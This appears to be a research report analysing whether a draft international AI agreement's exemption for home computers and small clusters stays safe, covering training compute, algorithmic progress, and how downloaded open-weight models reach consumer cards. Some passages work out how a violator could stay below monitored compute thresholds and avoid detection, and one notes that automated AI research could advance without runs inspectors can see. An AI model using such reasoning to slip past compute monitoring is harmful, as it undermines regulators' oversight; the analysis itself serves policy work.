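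An RTX 4090, with 24 gigabytes, could train a model of 14 billion parameters at 2,000 tokens per second. In two years it would process 126 billion tokens, or nine per parameter, less than half the number given by the rule of thumb. At that size, time limits training before memory does, so memory adds little to the safety margin. *Quartet II* could fit only 1.1 billion parameters on an RTX 5090, which has more memory than either card, but this was due more to its software than to the hardware.

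More memory doesn't make up for a slow chip either. Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop AI machine, has 128 gigabytes and can hold the 7-billion-parameter model without any transfers, but Schultheis and Alistarh found that it trained the model only a little over half as fast as the RTX 4090.

Memory matters more for models that use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them per token. The compute formula counts only the parameters in use, but the computer has to store all of them. At the roughly 8 bytes per parameter that Schultheis and Alistarh needed, training DeepSeek-V3 would take over 5,000 gigabytes of memory, about seven times what a DGX Station has.

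### How long a run can last

Training a model for two years on an RTX 5090 at its rated 575 watts would use about 10,000 kilowatt-hours, and the methods would be out of date by the end. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, argues that training runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of resources, because a developer who starts later can overtake them with better hardware and methods.

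*Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a reply that disputes the argument, sets out its algebra. Suppose a developer must finish by a fixed date, and the value of a day of computing grows at a continuous rate of *g* per year the later the run starts. Starting later gives the developer better hardware and methods but less time to use them, and the best compromise is a run of 1/*g* years. Epoch AI assumes that better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year and that hardware speed per dollar multiplies by 1.35 each year. Then *g* is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4, and the longest sensible run is 8.6 months. Uncertainty about the two trends widens this to between 6.1 and 14.2 months.

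In 8.6 months, an RTX 5090 performs 4.7 × 10^21 FLOP, or 1/210 of 10^24 FLOP. A DGX Station performs 1/18 of 10^24 FLOP in the same time.

These larger margins are not protection, because a run can physically continue past nine months, and waiting for better tools can produce a given result sooner. On Epoch AI's figures, someone facing a two-year run could wait about nine months, train for another nine with the improved tools, and finish more than six months early. The limit exists because training keeps getting cheaper, which weakens the case for the exemption.

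The limit on run length also depends on whether only hardware is improving or methods are too. Epoch AI's original analysis, *The longest training run* (2022), put it at 3.55 years in the first case and 1.22 years in the second. The draft agreement would restrict research into better methods, so a patient violator would have much less reason to delay starting a run. For a cluster of 16 H100s, the remaining deterrent is that a two-year run would be longer than any before it and might be detected, as MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* points out. A single gaming card, which draws less power than a kettle, would be much harder to notice.

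### Why the draft agreement sets its thresholds low

All of these margins are measured against legal or proposed thresholds. A threshold is a reasonable proxy for danger only if it was chosen well, and MIRI calls its own threshold a best guess.

Developers use formulas called scaling laws to predict how a model's errors in predicting text will fall as compute increases. These formulas can't establish how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model, because a lower error rate doesn't translate reliably into an ability to do particular tasks, and because they assume that methods and data stay the same.

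MIRI compares acting under this uncertainty to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. At the time of writing, MIRI did not consider frontier models dangerous in the relevant sense, but thought they might be close. AI companies had begun to say that they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. MIRI also expected an agreement to take one or two years to come into force, and by then the same amount of compute would train a more capable model.

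For these reasons, Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is slightly less than DeepSeek-V3 used and about a million dollars' worth of computing. They wanted a buffer below the level at which they expected danger, even though this meant banning runs that companies were already doing. As a precedent, they point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required its members to scrap existing warships.

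The monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP is meant to be high enough that hobbyists should not cross it by accident, and low enough for inspectors to see whether medium-sized runs are producing more capable models than before. The first reason is weaker for a DGX Station, whose owner could cross the threshold in under seven weeks. The draft also limits further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP, which would take a DGX Station about 15 months and an RTX 5090 about 15 years.

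Violations of a higher threshold would be easier to detect, because a training run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is far more conspicuous than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips. MIRI gave this little weight. It accepts that the thresholds are a gamble and that negotiators may need to change them.

Whether a consumer computer can train a dangerous model depends far more on how much compute such a model is assumed to need than on any detail of the hardware. If it needs 10^26 FLOP, an RTX 5090 running for two years falls short by a factor of 7,600. If it needs 10^23, the shortfall is less than a factor of eight, and if it needs 10^22, the card can train it in 18 months. The main evidence that 10^22 is safe is Scher and colleagues' observation that models trained at that scale have so far appeared innocuous. That observation is based on the methods of 2025 and may not hold for models trained with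 the same compute and better methods.

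## How algorithmic progress lowers the compute a dangerous model needs

Even after two years of training, a fast home computer falls short of 10^24 FLOP by a factor of about 80 and of 10^26 FLOP by a factor of about 8,000. These margins shrink as better methods and data let developers train equally capable models with less compute. Researchers call these reductions algorithmic progress.

The safety of a consumer exemption depends mostly on the catch-up rate, the factor by which the compute needed to match an already achieved capability falls each year. At a rate of 3×, a capability that first took 9 × 10^24 FLOP would take 3 × 10^24 a year later and 10^24 the year after that. This is different from frontier progress, which is how much the best models would improve if their developers' compute stayed the same. Catching up can be faster because a follower knows that the goal is possible and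 can often copy the leader's methods or train on the leading model's answers.

### The historical rate

Most later work starts from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text. Each result measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. They then fitted a scaling law with time added to it:

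error = (A ÷ N^α) × e^(−at) + (B ÷ D^β) × e^(−bt)

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and t is the time in years. The other letters, apart from the mathematical constant e, are values fitted to the data. In an ordinary scaling law, which lacks the two e terms, the error falls only as the model and its training data grow. The e terms make the error fall over time as well, even when N and D stay the same. One year of progress has the same effect as multiplying the parameters by e^(a/α) and the data by e^(b/β). Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the yearly saving in compute is the product of those two factors.

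Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. People usually round the factor to 3.

They also estimated the contribution of the transformer, the 2017 design that nearly all language models now use. It needed 7.2 times less compute than older designs for the same accuracy, although the true figure could be anywhere from 3.3 to 45.7. That saving equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

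The estimate covers only the main training run and leaves out post-training, which has since become much more important. It also assumes that all developers are equally good at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could badly bias the result, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

Extended from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a roughly 22,000-fold reduction in the compute needed for a given level of performance. Ho and colleagues did not observe a reduction that large in their data. They caution that their work gives no compelling evidence that an extremely small model can match a much larger one just by using every modern method. A forecast for home computers requires that kind of extrapolation.

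### Faster estimates for recent models

Aaron Scher, the lead author of the draft agreement, got a much higher figure for 2023 to 2025. His *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025) combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with an index that averages each model's scores on ten tests. For each level of the index, in steps of five points, Scher selected the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. He then drew a line through those models and used its slope to estimate the yearly reduction in compute.

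The slopes ranged from 2× a year at one level to about 30,000× at another. Scher gave more weight to the levels with better data and got an average of 57×, rounded to 60× in the title. The median was 16×. He forecast 20× for the following year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure would lie between 2× and 200×.

As a check, he compared two models from Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, scored higher, and took about a tenth of the compute to train. At that pace, the compute needed to reach a given score would fall by a factor of about 40 a year.

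One commenter objected that the result depended on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used far more compute than they needed. Scher removed both and still got an average of 44× and a median of 16×, and the commenter withdrew the objection. Other objections hold up better. Developers increasingly train with well-known tests in mind, and test questions leak into the training data, so newer models' scores can rise more than their capabilities. Many newer models also "reason" at length before they answer, which raises their scores but takes more compute each time someone uses them. Scher's method counts only training compute, so it leaves out this extra compute and overstates the savings.

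Scher thinks the extra running cost mostly doesn't matter for catastrophic risk, since a criminal or terrorist group could usually afford it. A home computer could still produce such an answer, though it might take a long time. Despite these doubts, the commenter agreed that 3× was too low and made a forecast for the next year that works out to about 13×.

Anson Ho, co-first author of the 2024 study, reviewed estimates of algorithmic progress in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Including their error ranges, these ran from about 1.1× to 300× a year. One source, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts results from many tests on a single scale, estimated 6× a year with its main method and 10× with a method much like Scher's. Ho's best guess, including post-training, was also about 10×, with an 80 per cent range of 2× to 50×. He warned that he might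 give a different number on another day.

The older figure of 3× measures progress in predicting text, while the newer figure of 10× measures progress in passing tests and includes some of the benefit of post-training. Passing tests is closer to what makes a model dangerous, so 10× is more relevant, but it rests on weaker data. Ho's range extends low enough to include the 3× estimate.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

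All of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in training runs of any size. If the savings were much larger in big training runs than in small ones, home computers would catch up more slowly than the averages suggest.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern transformer, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than half. Together they made the transformer 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM, the leading design before the transformer, whereas multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7 times. Even with a generous allowance for untested innovations, the total efficiency gain at small scale was less than 100 times, compared with the 22,000 times implied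 by the historical trend.

They then trained both designs at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9 times at an easy level of accuracy to 29 times at a harder one. They extended the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, and estimated a total compute saving of 3,360 times. Most of that saving came from two changes: the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with large budgets have gained far more from algorithmic progress than those with small ones.

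A home computer that runs for long enough could get nearly all the benefit of the methods found up to 2023. The small scale in these experiments is around 10^15 or 10^16 FLOP, which an RTX 5090 can perform in less than a minute. In two years, the same card can perform 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the scale at which the methods are estimated to reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3,360. The owner would miss out only on later methods that need 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP to be useful. The figure of 3,360 is uncertain because it comes from extrapolating the results of very small experiments across about five powers of ten.

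*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026) reports a larger experiment. It took a published model-building recipe and a public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on different combinations of the two. The largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, or about 13 hours on an RTX 5090. At that scale, six years of better recipes reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7, and six years of better data reduced it by a factor of 12. The combined saving was 1.57× a year.

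Karpathy's remake of GPT-2 suggests a similar pace. The cost of training a model of that quality fell by about 2.5× a year between 2019 and 2026. If cheaper hardware accounts for 1.3× a year, methods and data account for about 1.9× a year.

Both results concern weak models. Patel and Han used ten fairly easy tests, did no post-training, and left out synthetic data, meaning training text written by other models. They expect careful data selection to matter most for small models, which have little capacity for useless material. Someone with a home computer could take full advantage of this kind of progress because the improved datasets are public.

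Evidence also suggests that small models have improved quickly. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to the amount of compute, but found that better methods mattered much more below it. The least compute that any major developer needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold in about two years, to around 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP. An RTX 5090 could perform that in four and a half months. When they included small developers, the fall was close to 8,000-fold, though they give no breakdown of that figure.

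About half of the 50-fold saving came from techniques that particular companies kept to themselves. The techniques everyone shared gave a saving of 7.5× over the whole period, averaged over all the models, or roughly 3× a year. Someone working at home can count on the shared techniques but would need a leak or a lucky guess to get the rest. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that secrecy at the leading companies could considerably slow the progress of cheap models, but that these models would still catch up eventually if the field shared some of its methods.

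How much a small machine gains from algorithmic progress depends on how capable a model its owner wants and whether the best methods become public. A rate of 1.57× fits the weakest models and public methods. For models above 10^21 FLOP, the evidence supports 3× or more.

### Years until the exemption fails

With a constant yearly factor, it is simple to work out how long a margin would last. After *t* years, the compute needed has fallen by the yearly factor raised to the power *t*, and the margin is gone when that number equals the margin. This gives

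years until the exemption fails = log(margin) ÷ log(yearly factor)

At 3× a year, for example, a margin of 80 lasts log(80) ÷ log(3), or 4.0 years. Faster chips shorten this time because their yearly speedup multiplies the yearly factor. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, puts the improvement in training speed per dollar at around 1.3× a year, which the last two columns of the table include.

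| Yearly factor | Basis | Margin of 80 | Margin of 8,000 | Margin of 80, faster chips | Margin of 8,000, faster chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | Dwarkesh Podcast, small models | 9.7 years | 19.9 years | 6.1 years | 12.6 years |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 4.0 years | 8.2 years | 3.2 years | 6.6 years |
| 10× | Epoch AI, best guess | 1.9 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years | 3.5 years |
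| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | 1.1 years | 2.2 years | 1.0 years | 2.1 years |

Chip speed makes little difference except at the slowest rates of algorithmic progress. The 1.3× figure isn't specific to gaming cards and may be too high for them at present. The RTX 5090 improved on the RTX 4090's 8-bit speed by only about 11 per cent a year.

More powerful exempt machines have smaller margins. A DGX Station's margins of 6 and 630 would last 1.6 and 5.9 years if the compute a dangerous model needs fell by a factor of 3 each year, and 0.8 and 2.8 years if it fell by a factor of 10.

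The table shows when someone could begin a successful two-year run, so the model would come later. With a margin of 80 and a rate of 3×, the run could start after 4.0 years and finish after 6.0. Starting after 4.7 years would be slightly quicker, because better methods would cut training to 11 months and the run would finish after 5.6 years.

These are illustrations, not forecasts, mainly because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. If the true amount is a tenth of what a regulator assumes, the exemption fails 2.1 years earlier at 3× a year and one year earlier at 10×. A regulator who assumed a margin of 80 when it was really 8 would have less than two years before the exemption failed, even at the slower rate.

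The rate also differs from one skill to another. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 saved versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best scores developers reach with a given amount of pre-training compute (the compute for the main run, before post-training). On four of six tests, limits fitted to older models also held for newer ones, so the same compute gave roughly the same score as before. In mathematics, the limit kept rising. These results are hard to reconcile with a single catch-up rate of 10× for every skill, and they mean that an average over general tests could be far off for the skills that matter most here, such as helping someone design a pathogen.

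Progress may also be uneven. An advance as large as the transformer, which reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, would shrink an 80-fold margin to 11-fold at once. Gundlach and colleagues think that such rare advances account for most of the gains, with long periods of small refinements between them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) instead attributes improvements largely to many small changes that add up. Regulators could watch the margin shrink and adjust the exemption in time if progress is gradual, but a yearly review of thresholds could be too slow if gains come in jumps.

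### If frontier training stopped

The measured rates all come from a period in which companies kept training larger models. Halting frontier training, as the draft agreement would do, might also slow the catch-up, because small developers train on the output of stronger models and use methods that others tested with large amounts of compute.

After a halt, developers could still use existing models to train smaller ones. But a small model trained this way mostly acquires abilities that the larger one already has. As Ho points out in his review for Epoch AI, such training reduces the compute needed for capabilities that someone has already reached, but does not make higher ones reachable with the same compute. If the halt came before anyone had trained a dangerous model, home users would have none to copy. Some of the progress behind the 10× and 60× rates would then not help them, and the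 margins would last longer than the table shows. If the halt came after someone had trained a dangerous model, the fast rates would apply.

The other source of progress, experiments, would be harder to cut off. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute the original researchers used for each. About half would have been possible with at most eight H100s, or with no more total compute than training GPT-2 took. A quarter needed almost no operations because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, though researchers often needed many chips to test them. The experiments in the original transformer paper took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which an RTX 5090 could now perform in a little over two days.

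Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His count may understate the compute that research needs, because it leaves out failed experiments and much of the later work of checking that a method still helps in large models. It also treats every innovation as equal, so it can't show whether the half that needed less compute produced half of the savings. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the total required grew about 2.5× a year. On that trend, a typical one in 2028 would take 10^24 FLOP, the draft agreement's limit for a training run.

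Gundlach and colleagues expect a halt to have a stronger effect. They think the best methods may look unremarkable in small experiments, so researchers without large clusters would fail to recognise them. But this pattern may partly reflect what researchers have been looking for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that the field may have developed methods that favour large scale because its compute kept growing. Researchers with a fixed amount of compute might look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Barnett raises the same possibility.

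A cap on large training runs would slow progress overall, but it would also push the remaining researchers towards methods that suit exempt machines such as home computers. Nobody has observed the field under such a cap, so the size of either effect is a guess. The evidence suggests that progress would continue at some rate.

### Automated research

AI systems now do part of the research that reduces the compute needed for training. If they came to do most of it, the yearly factors in the table could rise. If one year brought the progress that now takes two, every figure in the table's first two columns of years would halve.

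There are indirect signs of faster work inside the companies. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, completed a piece of code representing very high effort on about 2 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8 per cent a year later. These figures cover only one software product, and writing more code doesn't necessarily lead to better training methods.

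In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more compute or human researchers. For this to happen in his model, AI must take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, or those tasks will limit progress. The compute needed to run AI must also fall quickly enough, or the available chips can't run enough automated researchers.

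Each condition requires a particular number to exceed 1. For the efficiency condition, the number is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. A value above 1 means that doubling cumulative research more than doubles efficiency, which is enough to sustain the next round of research. Tadepalli estimates that AI becomes about 2.5 times more efficient each year while research staff grow about 2.4 times, which gives 1.07. For the other condition, he gets 3.45. His efficiency figure comes mainly from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which estimates that better algorithms reduce the cost of running a model at a given level of performance by a factor of about 3 each year.

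Both numbers are uncertain. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 per cent of cases. He stresses that this isn't the probability of such an acceleration. The model leaves out researchers' need for compute to run experiments, which may be one of the largest obstacles. It also concerns the efficiency of running AI models, whereas the exemption's margin depends on the efficiency of training them.

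Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) finds that a shortage of training data would slow an acceleration in AI progress but not stop it. Phil Trammell argues in a 2026 report for Epoch AI that the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results could limit even millions of automated researchers.

Improving training data may be the easiest part of algorithmic progress to automate. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast article, Ryan Greenblatt noted that many past data improvements look like ones that automated researchers could find by training models on different data and comparing the results. Data selection was also the larger source of compute savings in the article's small training runs, so automating it could help owners of home computers more than the average rates of progress suggest.

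In *The Closing Window*, Barnett warns that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once an AI can do research, because the AI could improve training methods just by running, without a large training run for inspectors to detect.

Ho thinks the need for large training runs will probably prevent a runaway acceleration. But in his review for Epoch AI, he gives about a 15 per cent chance that training efficiency will improve by a factor of 100,000 in a single year once AI research is automated. At that rate, even the margin of 8,000 would be gone in a little over nine months.

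## How capable models come to run on consumer computers

The margins above apply to people who train a model at home. Most people would never need to, because they can download a model that a developer has trained on thousands of data-centre chips. The exemption can therefore fail even if no home computer trains a dangerous model.

### What a computer needs to run a model

A computer performs about two operations for each parameter it uses to generate a token, compared with six per token in training. Answering a question also involves far less text than training. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 7.4 × 10^13 FLOP. Training the model took about 40 billion times as much. An RTX 5090 would need 450 years for the training but could do the arithmetic for the answer in about a third of a second.

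In practice the card could not answer that fast, because DeepSeek-V3 doesn't fit in its memory. Memory is usually what decides whether a home computer can run a model:

memory needed = parameters × bytes per parameter

Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model that Alibaba released in August 2026, has 27 billion parameters. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, its weights take 54 gigabytes. At 8 bits they take 27 gigabytes, and at 4 bits they take 13.5, which fits easily in the RTX 5090's 32 gigabytes of memory. Training the model would take about 216 gigabytes at the 8 bytes per parameter that Schultheis and Alistarh needed.

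Besides its weights, a model keeps intermediate results in memory for every token of the conversation so far. *How much VRAM do you need for a local LLM?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that a setup that can handle a short chat may thus run out of memory on a long document. The same newsletter's guide to this model, *Qwen3.8-27B requirements* (2026), therefore recommends more memory than the formula gives: 24 gigabytes for the 4-bit version, 48 for the 8-bit version and 72 for the 16-bit version.

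Speed depends mostly on how fast the chip can read its memory, because it has to read every weight it uses again for each new token:

tokens per second ≈ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can read from memory each second. The RTX 5090's is 1,792 gigabytes per second. The 4-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B requires reading 13.5 gigabytes for each token, so the card could produce at most 1,792 ÷ 13.5, or about 130 tokens per second. Its arithmetic units could process nearly 4,000 tokens per second, so they are idle most of the time.

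Real speeds are lower, partly because of software. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* reports severe software bottlenecks that extra memory can't overcome. Small desktop machines often have plenty of memory but read it slowly. Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026) reports tests in which a $4,000 Corsair PC was the fastest for a single user, at 19.8 tokens per second. That is about 15 English words per second, still faster than most people read.

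A computer answering several people at once can use each reading of the weights for all of them. In the same tests, an ASUS machine produced a total of 40 tokens per second when handling eight requests at once. Data centres do this on a much larger scale, which is one reason they can run models more cheaply than a household.

### From a data centre to one graphics card

The first step is the release of the weights. Moonshot, a Chinese company, began selling online access to its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. Willison (2026) noted that day in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Moonshot published them on that date. According to Barnett, the weights of the top open models total about one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes). A household with a 100-megabit-per-second connection could download that in about 22 hours.

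A file that size is much too large for a gaming card, but developers have several ways to get similar abilities into a smaller one. The simplest is to train a small model for longer than its size would seem to justify. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its studies on the subject, includes a 2025 finding that developers had recently been using 20 times more data per parameter than the usual rule of thumb recommends. The developer pays for this training once, in a data centre, and everyone who downloads the model benefits.

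Such a model can also stay below existing training thresholds. Training a 27-billion-parameter model on 30 trillion tokens, for instance, would take 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP. This is less than half the European Union's threshold but nearly five times the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

Another method is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the answers of a larger one. In January 2025, DeepSeek used answers from its reasoning model R1 to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B. In Epoch AI's data, the original Qwen model scores 47 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and the distilled version scores 62. A later distilled model with 8 billion parameters scores 61. GPT-4, which Epoch AI lists at 1.8 trillion parameters, scored 31 in June 2023, not far above the 25 per cent that guessing would give. Some of the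 improvement comes from the newer models' longer reasoning.

Distillation requires only the larger model's answers, not its weights, so a company that keeps its weights secret but sells access to the model may still help others build small models.

Quantization shrinks a model without training a new one, by rounding each weight so that it fits in fewer bits. In a common 4-bit scheme, the software divides the weights into blocks of, say, 32 and gives each block a scale. If the scale is 0.1, the software stores a weight of 0.33 as the whole number 3 and later reads it back as 0.3. Four bits allow 16 whole numbers. The scale takes another 16 bits per block, or half a bit per weight, so a "4-bit" version of Qwen3.8-27B occupies about 15 gigabytes.

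Rounding loses some accuracy, and the loss grows as the number of bits falls. Bonsai 2, an extreme version of Qwen3.8-27B, limits each weight to three values. Bartlett (2026), in *A 27B for your 12 GB card. It lost one field*, found that this shrank the file to 7.2 gigabytes and that the model ran 1.8 times as fast as the 4-bit version. But Bonsai 2 got only 12 of 47 items right on his test of routing requests, compared with 19 for the 4-bit version. Both scores are poor, and this is one small test by one person.

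The last method is the mixture-of-experts design, which DeepSeek-V3 also uses. Each layer contains many blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component selects a few of them for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token, so it can run up to ten times as fast as a conventional model of its size. It scored 62 per cent on GPQA Diamond in April 2025, compared with 67 per cent for a conventional Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters.

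A model can use these methods together. Nvidia designed Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, with 74 billion parameters, to run in 24 gigabytes of memory. *A 74B model at 128K, on one used 3090* (Bartlett, 2026) describes running it on an RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020, at about 90 tokens per second, with room for a conversation of 128,000 tokens. If all the weights were on the card, they averaged at most 2.5 bits each. The speed suggests that the model uses only some of its weights for each token, because the card could read its whole memory only about 40 times per second.

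The RTX 3090 was released in 2020. By 2026, its owner could run a much more capable model on the same card by downloading one. An authority that classifies hardware by its speed at the time of sale would miss this change.

### How far a single card lags behind the frontier

The best measurement comes from a study that Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson published at Epoch AI in August 2025. They found that open-weight models that fit on one top gaming card took 6 to 12 months to match the best models of any size. Their reference card was the RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500 at the time.

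The comparison used four measures. GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro are tests with fixed questions. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines the results of several tests, and on LMArena, people vote between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. An updated version of Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 53 on the Intelligence Index in July 2025, about eight months after OpenAI's o1 scored 52. On LMArena, the same Qwen model rated slightly above the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released nine months earlier.

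A lag of several months can still mean a large difference in ability. When the study appeared, OpenAI's new GPT-5 scored 69 on the Intelligence Index, 16 points above the best model that fitted on one card.

Epoch AI also warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, supports this. It covered open-weight models of every size and found them 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can't train on questions they haven't seen, so the private tests probably measure the lag better.

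Some people who use small models for work are also less impressed than the scores would suggest. In *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, Ellis (2026) describes running Alibaba's models in a small software business and compares them with Anthropic's much larger Opus models. His workstation graphics card paid for itself within two or three months, but he could not trust the models to work unsupervised. They made things up and got stuck in endless loops, most often when he quantized them enough to fit a consumer card.

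No one has published a similar measurement for late 2026. If the lag were still 6 to 12 months, a home computer in December 2026 could run a model as capable as the frontier models of December 2025 to June 2026. That estimate may overstate the capability of small models, given the problem with benchmarks and the growth of the largest models since 2025.

At a catch-up rate of 3× a year, a training margin of 8,000 would last eight years, so even a two-year lag would be short by comparison. Downloading a model avoids the eight-year wait because a data centre has already done the training. If frontier developers built a dangerous model, and others kept matching the frontier and publishing small models as they do now, the second condition would probably fail long before the first.

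### How far the largest open-weight models lag

Most published estimates of the open-weight lag cover models of any size, and these estimates are shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding the first publicly sold proprietary model to reach an open-weight model's score on an Artificial Analysis index. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched the score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had achieved 64 days earlier. No open-weight model had overtaken Kimi K3.1 Pro by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

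The lag has been this short before. By Raschka's method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months for models since January 2026. These figures compare only publicly available models. The leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the true lag is longer.

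Cybersecurity is a better test of danger than a general index, and open-weight models lag further behind in it. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) puts the lag at 6-7 months for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on an index of cybersecurity tests. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that this places it between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best proprietary models had reached 171 by October. Some of the scores come from only a few tests.

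The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests, including simulated company networks that a model must break into step by step. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this lag has broadly held since. Kimi's weights came out five months after Mythos 5, which dates from June 2026. The simulated networks lacked some of the defences of real ones, at least in the July tests.

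Very few people could run these models at home. Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). Raschka lists Ergo at 1.1 trillion parameters, of which it uses 55 billion per token. The table applies the memory formula to several models, excluding the memory needed for the conversation.

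| Model | Parameters | Gigabytes at 16 bits | Gigabytes at 4 bits | RTX 5090s needed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 54 | 13.5 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 1,342 | 336 | 11 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 2,200 | 550 | 18 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 | 1,400 | 44 |

A home computer can run a model that is too big for its memory by reading the weights from a solid-state drive, but this is very slow. At 4 bits per weight, Ergo needs 27.5 gigabytes of weights for each token. A fast consumer drive reads roughly 10 gigabytes per second, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would take about 45 minutes.

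An exemption that covers small clusters as well as home computers would allow both Ergo and Kimi K3 to run unmonitored. The draft agreement leaves up to 16 H100s unmonitored, which together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, more than twice what Ergo needs at 4 bits. A group of 18 RTX 5090s would also stay below the limit. Kimi K3 would need 44 of these cards, which would exceed the limit. But it would just fit into two linked DGX Stations, which together have about 1,500 gigabytes and stay below the limit. The limit is based only on computing speed, but running a model depends more on memory.

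Barnett thinks it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on an unmonitored cluster, because frontier models are small compared with the hardware that trains them. The figures for today's largest open models support this. It is less certain whether the same model could run on an ordinary gaming PC, which depends on how much of its ability remains in a smaller version.

### What slows the spread

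The prices of ordinary computers rose in 2026 because AI data centres were buying so much memory that chips ran short. Used graphics cards became more expensive too. Bartlett collected 226 eBay sales of the RTX 3090 from late October and early November and found a median price of $1,580, up from $1,499 in mid-October. Nvidia also charged $1,499 for the card when it was new in 2020.

High prices mean fewer people buy a capable machine, and they may discourage makers from putting more memory into the next generation of gaming cards. But they don't reduce the number of cards people already own. They also do little to stop someone with a serious plan to cause harm, who needs only one machine and can probably afford $1,580.

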